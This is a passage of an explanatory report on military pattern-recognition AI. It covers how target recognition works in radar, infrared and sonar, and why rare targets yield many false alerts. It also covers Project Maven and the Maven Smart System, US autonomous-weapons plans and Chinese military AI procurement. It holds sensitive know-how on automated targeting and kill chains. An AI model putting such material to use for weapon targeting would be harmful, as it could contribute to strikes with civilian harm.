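# Military pattern-recognition AI in the United States, China, Russia and Britain: who is ahead, and does competition lead to less careful use?

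## What is military pattern-recognition AI, and how does it find a target?

Military pattern-recognition AI is software that learns from examples to detect and classify things in sensor data, such as a tank in drone video, a ship in a radar image or a submarine in underwater sound. When the data are images or video, engineers call it computer vision. Armed forces also use an older term, automatic target recognition, for software that marks and labels possible military targets in sensor data.

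The older term, automatic target recognition, comes from radar work. In *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a survey from China's National University of Defense Technology, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace the classic design to a 1993 proposal by Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. The software first discarded the parts of a scene that clearly held no target, then separated real targets from clutter that resembled them, and finally identified each target's type. Engineers designed the features used to recognise targets by hand. From the 2010s, neural networks, which learn features from labelled examples, replaced most of this manual design.

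Armed forces want the software mainly because they collect far more data than people can review. The technology chief of the satellite company Maxar estimates that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The United States, China, Russia and Britain are all pursuing military pattern-recognition AI. Which of them is ahead, and whether their rivalry leads them to use the software less carefully, depends a good deal on how it detects a target and how detection goes wrong. This section uses the example of a mobile missile launcher parked at the edge of a wood.

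### What the sensors record

An ordinary camera records reflected light in fine detail, which helps both the software and the person checking it, but it fails in darkness, smoke and cloud. An infrared sensor records the heat that objects give off, so it works at night. *Target recognition*, an overview from the engineers' professional association IEEE, rates it as particularly effective against camouflage. A launcher whose engine ran ten minutes ago stands out against cold ground. After a day in the sun, a vehicle and the ground can be nearly the same temperature, which makes the vehicle harder to pick out.

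Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works through cloud, day or night. An aircraft or satellite sends out radar pulses as it moves and combines the echoes to produce an image as sharp as a much larger antenna would. The image misleadingly resembles a photograph. Grainy "speckle" covers all of it, and the top of a tall object can return its echo before the base does, which makes the object appear to lean towards the sensor (an effect called layover). Zhou and colleagues stress that even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. Training data are scarce because labelling these images takes expertise and collecting them costs much more than collecting photographs.

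Sonar uses sound because light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater. Active sonar sends a pulse and times the echo, while passive sonar only listens. Software can turn the recording into a picture of frequency against time, in which a propeller or pump leaves steady lines. A neural network can then classify that picture much as it would a photograph. Temperature and salinity bend the path of sound, so the same submarine can leave a different trace in another sea or season. Navies keep their submarine recordings secret, so outsiders have much less data to test on than they do for radar. Outsiders can more easily observe demand for such technology. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and found many for technology to detect US naval forces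 on and under the sea.

Radio receivers pick up what the target transmits. Software identifies a radar by comparing its frequency, pulse length and pulse spacing with a library of known emitters, and bearings from several receivers give its position. This method cannot find a launcher whose crew keeps its radios and radars off.

### From image to alert

Before software can find a launcher, people have to collect images of launchers and mark where the launchers appear in them. This was difficult for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to bring AI to intelligence and targeting. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme, told The Wire China that the team had access to years of old drone footage but could not use it with current systems. Volunteers from the armed services did the first labelling. Their work was inconsistent, and some got so frustrated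 that they wrote expletives on the images. Commercial firms followed, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses US satellite and aerial imagery, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

The next step is to train a neural network on the labelled images. A computer stores each image as a grid of numbers. The network passes these numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic, controlled by millions of adjustable values called weights, and produces a guess about what the image shows. The training program measures how far the guess is from the human label, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Developers keep some labelled images out of the training and use them to test the network.

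The network has no built-in definition of a launcher. It learns whatever features separate the labelled classes, and these may not be part of the vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this on MSTAR, a public US set of radar images of ten military vehicles on which modern networks score about 99%. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, because something in the ground differed from one vehicle's images to the next.

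Once trained, the network processes new images and outputs candidate boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if someone has checked the scores against the truth in similar conditions. A simple classifier also has to choose from a fixed list of labels, even when an analyst would want the answer "unknown". In another of Shaya's experiments, a network was trained on images of 30 vehicle types from two viewing angles and ten more types from only one. Because of that gap, when it was tested on the ten types at the missing angle, 45° away from their training images, it misidentified 89.5% of the images as one of the other 30 types.

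The last setting is the alert threshold, the score above which the software alerts a person. Raising it reduces false alerts but causes the software to miss more launchers. Older radar detectors adjust the threshold automatically to the surrounding clutter to keep the false-alarm rate constant. Even when the threshold adjusts automatically, a person has to decide how many wasted checks to accept to avoid missing one launcher, since training cannot determine that number.

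### How many alerts are right

Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real targets. Suppose 100 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, and a detector finds 90% of the launchers but wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles. It produces 90 true alerts and 99 false ones, so more than half of its alerts are wrong.

The cause is the rarity of launchers. If *p* is the share of launchers among all vehicles, *r* the recall and *f* the share of other vehicles that the detector wrongly flags, then:

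precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, the detector's precision is 48%. In a convoy where one vehicle in ten is a launcher, its precision is 91%. To reach 90% in the original mix of vehicles, its developers would have to cut the false-flag rate from 1% to about 0.1%. Accuracy, the share of all vehicles classified correctly, does not reveal this problem, because the detector scores 98.9% while a useless one that never flags anything scores 99%.

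In unfamiliar terrain both error rates can worsen together. Suppose the detector now finds 30% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Familiar terrain | Unfamiliar terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found, of 100 | 90 | 30 |
| Other vehicles wrongly flagged, of 9,900 | 99 | 495 |
| Alerts to check | 189 | 525 |
| Precision | 48% | 6% |
| Launchers that raise no alert | 10 | 70 |

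A second sensor can correct much of this. If an infrared camera with the same error rates checked each of the 189 alerts from familiar terrain, it would confirm 81 launchers and about one other vehicle, raising precision to roughly 99% but lowering recall to 81%. This calculation assumes that the two sensors make unrelated mistakes, but a good decoy can fool both. A force can instead accept an alert from either sensor, which finds more launchers but produces more false alerts. IEEE reports that combining optical and infrared sensors has raised the probability of detection by 11 to 17 percent over a single sensor.

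Much of what newer military platforms do is combine data feeds. The Maven Smart System, a software platform built mainly by Palantir, shows Maven's detections and links them to planning and strikes. At the US command for the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Ukraine's Delta system takes in drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensors and electronic-warfare feeds, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

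An analyst then checks the possible target. In the Maven Smart System it appears inside a yellow box on the screen, and the analyst confirms or rejects the label, with other feeds available for checking. In the launcher example, roughly half of the alerts are real in familiar terrain, compared with about one in 17 in unfamiliar terrain. Careful review can remove the false alerts if the analyst has time and resists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but it can't recover the 70 launchers for which the system produced no alert.

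### Why data from the battlefield matter

The unfamiliar-terrain column is an invented example of a real and common failure. It illustrates domain shift, a change between training conditions and conditions of use that can lower accuracy, such as a move from desert to snow. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a radar data set of 40 civilian vehicle types in several kinds of scene, because earlier collections came from near-ideal surroundings. Shaya trained a network on the data set's two simplest scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network named the vehicle correctly in 96.8% of the images held back from training in those scenes, but in only 22.8% of images from a factory, a city and woodland.

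When Shaya removed the background from both training and test images, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network. Most of the accuracy loss remained, however. The cut-outs kept some ground around each vehicle, and clutter close to a vehicle may well change its radar image too. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better. Telling 40 vehicle types apart is harder than telling a launcher from a lorry, so these results don't show how much accuracy a military system would lose.

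Accuracy also falls when the radar views a target from an angle far from those in the training data. With the amount of training data held fixed, mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. This problem at least has a simple safeguard, as Shaya points out. The radar operator always knows the viewing angle, so the system can pass an image to an analyst whenever the library has nothing from a similar angle.

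Maven's developers ran into domain shift in the field. According to Manson, the accuracy of detectors that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% or lower in the green landscape of the Philippines. In Ukraine, the detectors failed to recognize objects in snow. The team gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the software. Detection scores began to recover, but this took time.

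That delay makes images from the likely battlefield a military asset, while the network itself usually is not. Shaya's main network, ConvNeXt, is a public design that anybody can download already trained on ordinary photographs. But a rival cannot download a large, correctly labelled collection of images showing the other side's launchers in their own forests, in each season and from the angles at which the rival's sensors will pass over. A force that has such a collection when a war starts can use its detectors in the first days, while a force without one has to collect, label and retrain during the fighting. For this reason, the United States began a big effort in 2023 to gather images of Chinese vessels. Manson reports that its software can now recognize a Chinese destroyer, though less accurately than anyone there would want. On a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray can be enough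 to interrupt tracking.

Such collections also become outdated when an army repaints its vehicles or welds cages over them, because the vehicles no longer look like the examples in the data. Public data sets are a poor guide to what each country holds, because military collections are secret. Every open radar data set for target detection that Zhou and colleagues list from 2017 onward comes from China, but most of them show ships or aircraft.

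### The six steps of a strike

Detection begins what soldiers call the kill chain, the process of finding a target, striking it and assessing the damage. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, divides the chain for unplanned targets into six steps. In practice they overlap, and an armed drone may complete the first two almost at once.

| Step | What the force does | What pattern recognition contributes |
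|---|---|---|
| Find | Detects a possible target | Scans wide areas and flags candidates |
| Fix | Confirms its identity and exact position | Classifies the object, using several sensors |
| Track | Keeps continuous watch on it | Links detections from one frame to the next |
| Target | Selects weapon and timing, checks legal limits and likely civilian harm, obtains approval | Little directly; other software ranks the available weapons |
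| Engage | Confirms that the target is hostile and strikes | Can steer a weapon in its last seconds |
| Assess | Establishes whether the strike worked | Compares images from before and after |

Pattern recognition is used mainly in the first three steps and the last, and even there its results are incomplete. The doctrine distinguishes three levels of identification: whether something is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of platform it is, and what it intends to do. A vision model is best at identifying the type of platform. It can label a tank as a T-72, but Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s, and a single picture does not show intent. Assessment, the last step, is also difficult. Manson says that in Ukraine the American software could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off.

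The Air Force also warns that the fourth step can take the longest because so many requirements have to be met. Finding targets faster therefore does not shorten the whole chain by the same amount. It sends more possible targets to the people who check no-strike lists and estimate civilian harm, and unless more people do this work, either a queue forms or each check gets shorter.

### Recognition, decision support and autonomous weapons

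The same launcher detector can be used in three different ways. Used alone, it performs target recognition by drawing a box around the launcher and labeling it. In a decision-support system, its output is combined with other data to suggest targets or actions to a person who decides. The Maven Smart System does this when it compares aircraft near a detected launcher by distance, fuel and time to strike, and presents the options. A drone that uses the detector to pick out a launcher and attacks it with no further human action is an autonomous weapon.

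Language models are a recent addition to the middle group. A vision model turns pixels into entries, each with a label, a place, a time and a score. A language model works mainly on text. It can take in thousands of those entries along with written reports, then answer a typed question such as which launchers have moved since yesterday. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that these models can find patterns across time in the detections and help analysts develop courses of action. An unnamed official at the agency credited them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. These figures come from one official and don't measure accuracy. If the vision model has mistaken a lorry for a launcher, the language model may repeat the mistake in fluent prose and omit the original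 score. Chinese buyers also want to combine the two kinds of model. Probasco and colleagues quote a PLA request for a system that would integrate video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources.

The legal and political argument is mostly about the border between decision support and autonomous weapons. No international forum has an agreed definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by the operator's role. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't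 Need an Overhaul* notes that it is unclear how the Pentagon interprets "specific target groups". If an operator selects a column of vehicles and the drone's software chooses which one to hit, both labels seem arguable.

The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, says decision-support software can supply information to a weapon without making it autonomous, as long as a human makes the decision. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguishes the two by the phase of targeting in which they are used. Autonomous weapons operate only when a force carries out the attack, while decision support is used in several phases, though SIPRI acknowledges that the distinction can be unclear in practice. CSIS thinks software that selects targets and directs other weapons onto them without a human operator should itself count as an autonomous weapon, even if it runs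 on a server far from the front. The question became practical in June 2026, when a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive and required yearly reviews afterwards.

CSIS has a point that a munition flying to coordinates chosen by software doesn't select its own target. But these definitions all assume that outsiders can tell whether a person made the decision. To an outsider, an analyst who studies each launcher for ten minutes and one who approves a list of fifty in the same time both appear to be using a decision-support system.

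## What has the United States fielded, and what are its priorities?

The flagship American system, the Maven Smart System, had more than 100,000 users in the US military by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Outsiders know much more about how widely it is used than about how often it is right. Pentagon officials talk freely about users and targets struck, but Project Maven's budget is classified and the programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

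Much of what is publicly known about its failures comes from Katrina Manson's hundreds of interviews for her book. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, raises the possibility that some of her sources gave her a curated view.

### From drone video to a targeting platform

Lieutenant General John Shanahan, the Pentagon's director of defense intelligence, said in 2017 that American analysts stared at drone video for six to eleven hours at a time (AIwire, 2017). Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, wanted software to screen the video first. A colleague went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. In a demonstration, the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved Project Maven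 in April 2017 and wanted it in real use by the end of the year.

Cukor's team met the deadline by sending object-detection software to special operations forces in Somalia, who found it useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped the operators get some value from the software, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus.

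Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives a much more favorable account of the first deployment, which it places in the Middle East. It reports that a week into combat trials, the algorithm was identifying people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy. The two accounts may describe different sites. Both could also be true of the same software, because when targets are rare, most alerts can be false even if accuracy is high.

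By 2018 Maven was running at more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. That year Google's employees discovered that their company was supplying some of the algorithms, and their protests led Google not to renew its contract. Manson told The Wire China that a startup called Xnor.ai then continued work on the algorithms, until Apple bought the startup in early 2020 and stopped the work.

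When Google left, Cukor also lost his preferred partner for a bigger plan. He wanted a kind of Google Earth for war, on which a user could click a white dot, take its coordinates and aim at it, Manson said on the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). He took the idea to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had helped bring to US forces in Afghanistan in 2011. Palantir's prototype largely won out over other candidates and became the Maven Smart System. The platform is one part of Project Maven, which also produces the detection models.

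The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, began testing the platform for targeting in 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the opening of a Bloomberg article, which describes one evening that summer. A program scanned satellite images, suggested a target and prompted soldiers to confirm it. Once they had confirmed the target, a decommissioned tank, the system sent a message to a HIMARS rocket launcher. Maven had begun training models on satellite images that year because an enemy can shoot down or jam a drone more easily than a satellite.

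After Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used its detectors in a real war. They performed badly until the suppliers retrained them. By May the corps was frequently sending the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest", a phrase chosen to avoid implying that the United States was picking targets and had therefore entered the war. Each point often included an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. With Maven's help, the corps sent 70 points on some days and 267 on its busiest day. These counts do not show how many points were real targets or how many the Ukrainians hit.

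The platform then spread quickly. A five-year contract in May 2024 allowed for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field such as space (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Every combatant command now has it, and NATO acquired its own version in spring 2025. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), an excerpt from Manson's book, reports that the detection algorithms are also used outside the platform, in submarines, in space operations, on autonomous boats and in sonar systems belonging to the United States, Britain and Australia.

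In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to turn the Maven Smart System into a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is a formally approved purchase with its own line in the defence budget, so the order committed the department to keeping the platform for years. Press reports from that autumn mention the order but do not confirm that the change was completed.

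Before official user numbers came out, CSIS estimated that there were roughly 80,000 users by taking a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and applying Palantir's claim that the number doubled every six months. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, has since reported about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. The January figure matches Palantir's claimed growth rate almost exactly, and the September figure is compatible with slightly slower growth.

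Many of these people never use the platform to look for targets. The Pentagon now also uses it for logistics, readiness and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that a broader licence took effect in the Marine Corps on 1 October. The user count therefore measures the military's dependence on Palantir better than its use of pattern recognition.

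That dependence is growing. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) describes an August memo that told agencies to find uses for the company's software without giving the justification that no-bid contracts require. Jon Bateman, the podcast's host and a former Pentagon adviser, worries that such a central supplier could raise its prices or stop innovating.

It has also become harder to find out who is in charge. The Pentagon's AI office, which oversees the platform, became the Super Intelligence Office this autumn, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Its website now names only two leaders. In November Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

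### What an operator sees and does

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the version that the 18th Airborne Corps helped to develop. An operator works from a map of friendly forces and targets, and can choose which detection algorithms to run on incoming images. If an algorithm marks a missile launcher and an analyst confirms the detection, staff check that the launcher is a lawful target, rank it against other targets and match it with a unit that can fire.

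The request for approval goes up the chain of command in the same software. After the strike, analysts examine new images and store their damage assessment there. What users see depends on their role and security clearance, so allied officers can work in the system without seeing everything in it.

Much of the time saved comes from putting all this in one place. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. Cukor estimates that analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. So part of any gain in speed would remain even if the detectors were poor.

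Staff also use the platform's language models for office work. According to CSIS, one tool works on documents a user uploads, and another helps staff apply the rules on which intelligence they may share with an ally, normally a slow process. Anthropic's Claude has been the underlying model, though the company's dispute with the Pentagon has put Claude's future there in doubt.

### How fast is it, and how often is it right?

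The best-known claim about the platform's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps practised finding and striking targets. Probasco reports that the corps performed as well as the US cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient targeting cell in US history. The corps used about 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 for the Iraq cell.

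Probasco interviewed members of the corps, officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise. The study does not include the underlying measurements, so it is unclear whether "performance" means the number of targets, the time spent on each or something else. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, which is easier than fighting an enemy who hides and jams signals. Two decades of better communications would presumably have shrunk the cell somewhat even without AI.

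Army leaders hope eventually to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people divided the targets and each decided alone, each person would have an average of 72 seconds per target.

The tenfold and fivefold gains that an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency described to Manson apply to the whole military and start from under 100 targets a day. The official said computer vision raised the number the United States could hit to 1,000 a day, and language models raised it to 5,000. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson, describes the same figures as targets the system could *process*, which is a weaker claim because hitting a target also requires an aircraft or a missile to reach it.

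The Iran war suggests the weaker reading is safer. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but Stanley's total of 13,000 in 38 days averages about 340 a day. The software may well be able to handle 5,000 targets a day, but US forces have not shown that they can strike nearly that many day after day.

The public figures on accuracy are few and old:

| Setting | Reported result | Source |
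|---|---|---|
| First combat trials, about the end of 2017 | About 80% accuracy | Trajectory Magazine, citing Defense One |
| Early use by special operators | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus, from Manson's book |
| The Philippines | 30% accuracy or lower | Manson, in The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | Detection scores of 10 to 30% | Manson, in The Wire China |
| Tests reported in 2024 | About 60% of objects identified, against 84% for human analysts | Bloomberg |

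The table's figures can't be read as a trend because they may not measure the same thing. The "more than half wrong" figure concerns precision, the share of detections that are correct. The Ukrainian scores and the 60% may be closer to recall, the share of real targets that are detected, but nobody has published the test images, definitions or false-alert rates behind them. A system that scores 60% would be useful if it raised few false alerts, but thousands of them could overwhelm analysts.

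The 2024 comparison is the most informative because it includes people. Maven's developers had struggled to judge their algorithms partly because they had no human baseline, Manson told The Wire China. They also argued that such comparisons were unfair, since software can search areas too large for any team of analysts to cover and then leave people to check the results. That argument is reasonable for wide searches. If 100 launchers are spread evenly over a region, software that searches all of it and detects 60% of them will find 60, while analysts who detect 84% but have time to search only a tenth of the region will find about eight. The argument is much weaker once an alert is on the screen and somebody has to decide whether the object is a launcher or a lorry.

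Today's models may be much better. The corps and its suppliers worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made one algorithm worse, the developers could quickly improve it. But no newer accuracy percentages appear to be public. When Stanley praised the system in September 2026, he cited the number of targets struck and called the result "magic on the battlefield". The productivity claims show that Americans can now move many more possible targets through the kill chain with fewer people, but not how many of those targets the software identified correctly.

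### What the Pentagon has asked Congress to fund

The Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control for the 2027 budget year, and another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, according to Kraus. CSIS gives a narrower figure of $2.3 billion, which covers the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a companion battle-management platform.

These sums may overlap, so adding them together could count some money twice. The $2.3 billion is probably part of the $58.5 billion, since the Pentagon describes both as spending on command and control. Kraus treats the two large requests as separate, which would make $112.5 billion, but a drone's control software could plausibly fall under either. Both requests also cover much besides pattern recognition, such as remotely piloted drones. As requests, they show what the Pentagon wants to spend, which may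 differ from what Congress approves.

Computing power is one item on the list. Mazol said in September that developers cannot train a model on classified data in an ordinary commercial data centre. The Pentagon has therefore asked Congress to fund a programme called AI Arsenal, in which contractors would run secure data centres owned by the government. It also wants portable computing equipment that troops can use near the fighting. A force that has to retrain its recognition models during a war will need this computing power.

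The Pentagon also has problems that money alone will not solve. The Maven Smart System is now central to a long-running plan to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services and their allies. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide that plan and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals. It also found that the services were duplicating each other's work and that restrictive rules limited data sharing.

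### The seven projects of the January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy built around seven "pace-setting projects". Each project has a single accountable leader and reports progress monthly, and each was due to give users a first demonstration within six months.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
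| Swarm Forge | Pair elite units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with AI, and against it |
| Agent Network | Develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Speed up AI-enabled simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more dynamic, with results that officials can interpret |
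| GenAI.mil | Give commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Develop AI agents for office work |

None of the seven is a computer-vision project, and the unclassified memo does not mention Maven. This probably reflects confidence in Maven more than a loss of interest, since two months later Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record. The strategy now focuses on what happens after detection. Agent Network, for instance, would use software agents to help plan and carry out strikes. These agents would have to rely on detections from systems like Maven's, and any errors in those detections would pass into a longer automated process.

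Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who issued the memo, also ordered officials to put speed first and remove obstacles to fielding, including testing rules. His orders on data may matter more for pattern recognition. He gave every part of the department 30 days to deliver catalogues of its data, and anyone who refuses a request from the AI office must justify the refusal within seven days.

The strategy lists combat data from two decades of operations among the country's main advantages and says no other military can replicate it. This is true in a sense, but Maven's record weakens the claim. The military spent most of those two decades fighting insurgents in Afghanistan and the Middle East, and detectors trained on desert images failed in the Philippines and in Ukrainian snow. The images of Chinese vessels that the military has collected since 2023 are likely to be more useful against China.

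### Autonomous weapons and the planned command

Robert Work told Manson that he had always seen AI as a step towards autonomy, which he divided into two kinds. "Autonomy at rest" meant a digital system that would find targets and act as mission control, roughly what the Maven Smart System has become. "Autonomy on the move", which has proved much harder, meant putting AI on drones, uncrewed vessels and weapons.

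Manson describes two secret programmes of this kind. Goalkeeper is a drone launched from the side of a ship. Its developers first meant it to defend the ship and later adapted it to attack. Whiplash turns jet skis into armed boats that steer themselves, on the theory that America cannot match China's shipyards but leads the world in making jet skis. The CIA tried rudimentary versions in the war in Ukraine, and one jet ski washed up on the Turkish coast. Both programmes continue without their old names.

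In March 2026 Manson said automatic target recognition had not been successful on these drones. Engineers had adapted Maven's algorithms, which looked for things like tanks in satellite images, and trained them on pictures of Chinese ships. But it was difficult to get the software onto many kinds of drone, and the software tended to arrive late. Bureaucratic infighting slowed the work, and some drone companies preferred their own algorithms.

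The military might use such software anyway in a war at sea. Manson has heard the argument that once civilian ships have had time to leave a marked area, anything still there is probably hostile, so a drone needs to detect only that a vessel is present. Targets would then be common rather than rare, so even a weak detector would usually be right when it flagged a vessel. If nine vessels in ten are hostile, and a detector finds only 60% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others, about 98% of the vessels it flags are still hostile. The danger is that some of the non-hostile vessels will be American. The calculation also fails if fishing boats stay behind, and it could never apply to a city.

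The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is now trying to produce autonomous weapons for use in the air, at sea and underwater. In January 2026 it opened a $100 million contest for drone swarms that troops could direct by voice, and several language model developers entered. A language model could interpret an order such as "go left", but it would not by itself improve a drone's ability to tell one ship from another.

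On 30 September, Hegseth announced a much larger organization, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each of the armed services would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters and to speed up bulk purchases of cheap uncrewed systems.

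The command is still mostly a plan. Vincent (2026) obtained the schedule that its planners issued on 30 November and described it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The planners intend to send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and begin initial operations by 1 October. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, and the planners aim to discuss its purchasing powers with lawmakers by the end of December. They wrote that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if no legislation follows.

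## What is China buying and building?

Outsiders know more about what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants from pattern recognition than about what it already uses. China has published no equivalent of the Pentagon's figures on Maven's users and targets. But the PLA has posted thousands of AI purchase requests online, many aimed at commercial firms that had never worked for it. Some describe in detail the software it wants.

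### Intelligentization and the enemy's weak points

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernization in three stages. Mechanization provides modern ships, vehicles and other machinery, informatization links them through networks and data, and intelligentization adds AI and related technologies. The stages overlap, and the official goal for 2027 is to speed up all three together.

The PLA considers information the decisive element of modern war. Its theory of "system destruction warfare" calls for paralysing an enemy by striking critical nodes, such as communication networks, sensors and command systems. A newer concept, multi-domain precision warfare, adds AI to this plan. According to the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, the PLA wants to feed data from all its forces into one network, use AI to process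 it quickly, and then direct its combined firepower at weak points in the American system.

If an American carrier group were approaching Taiwan, the PLA might attack the radar aircraft that gives the ships early warning and the satellite that relays their messages, rather than most of the ships themselves. Pattern recognition can help find both targets. But correctly identifying an aircraft doesn't show how much its loss would hurt the group. That depends on which ships use its data and whether they have a substitute. To choose the most important targets, the PLA also has to work out who communicates with whom, for instance from intercepted radio traffic. This helps explain why so many of its requests involve combining different kinds of data.

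The PLA's theory of intelligentized warfare is well ahead of its practice. The Pentagon judged that in 2024 the PLA was still developing its doctrine for this kind of warfare and experimenting with different AI tools. The PLA also updates its doctrine slowly. It began issuing the current generation in November 2020, 21 years after the previous one, and its leaders have complained that they can't keep updating it as they learn.

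### Two studies of what the PLA buys

Most of the public evidence on purchases comes from two studies by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco and colleagues studied requests for proposals, in which the PLA describes what it wants and invites bids. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers the notices that announce who won a contract.

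| | Requests for proposals | Contract awards |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | More than 9,000 | 2,857, won by 1,560 organizations |
| Period | January 2023 to December 2024 | The same, with some contracts from early 2023 missing |
| What they reveal | The capabilities the PLA wants | Who supplies it, and often at what price |
| What they leave out | Whether anybody delivered a working product | Most technical detail |

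Both teams used keyword searches and a language model to pick out the AI-related documents. A small OpenAI model also translated the requests and extracted their main facts. The researchers then read a large subset and checked the translations against the Chinese originals.

Probasco and colleagues defined "AI-related" broadly, so the 9,000 requests include virtual-reality equipment, factory robots and data storage as well as target recognition. They reported where they noticed a concentration of effort, but did not count requests by task because some were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks. Their study therefore does not show whether target recognition accounts for half of the requests or a twentieth.

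McFaul and colleagues used the award notices to examine the 338 suppliers that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. The state-owned companies won larger contracts, worth $747,340 on average, compared with $170,048 for the companies that reported no state ownership. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, whose products include military radars, won 90.

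Some of the other contract winners specialise in recognition. PIESAT, a listed satellite company, sells automatic target recognition and software that combines radar data with other images. The Institute of Automation, a computer-vision centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, won a contract for algorithms that pick out magnetic anomalies. The researchers say only that this would probably help with advanced sensing, but detecting magnetic anomalies is a well-known way to find submarines, whose steel hulls slightly disturb the Earth's magnetic field.

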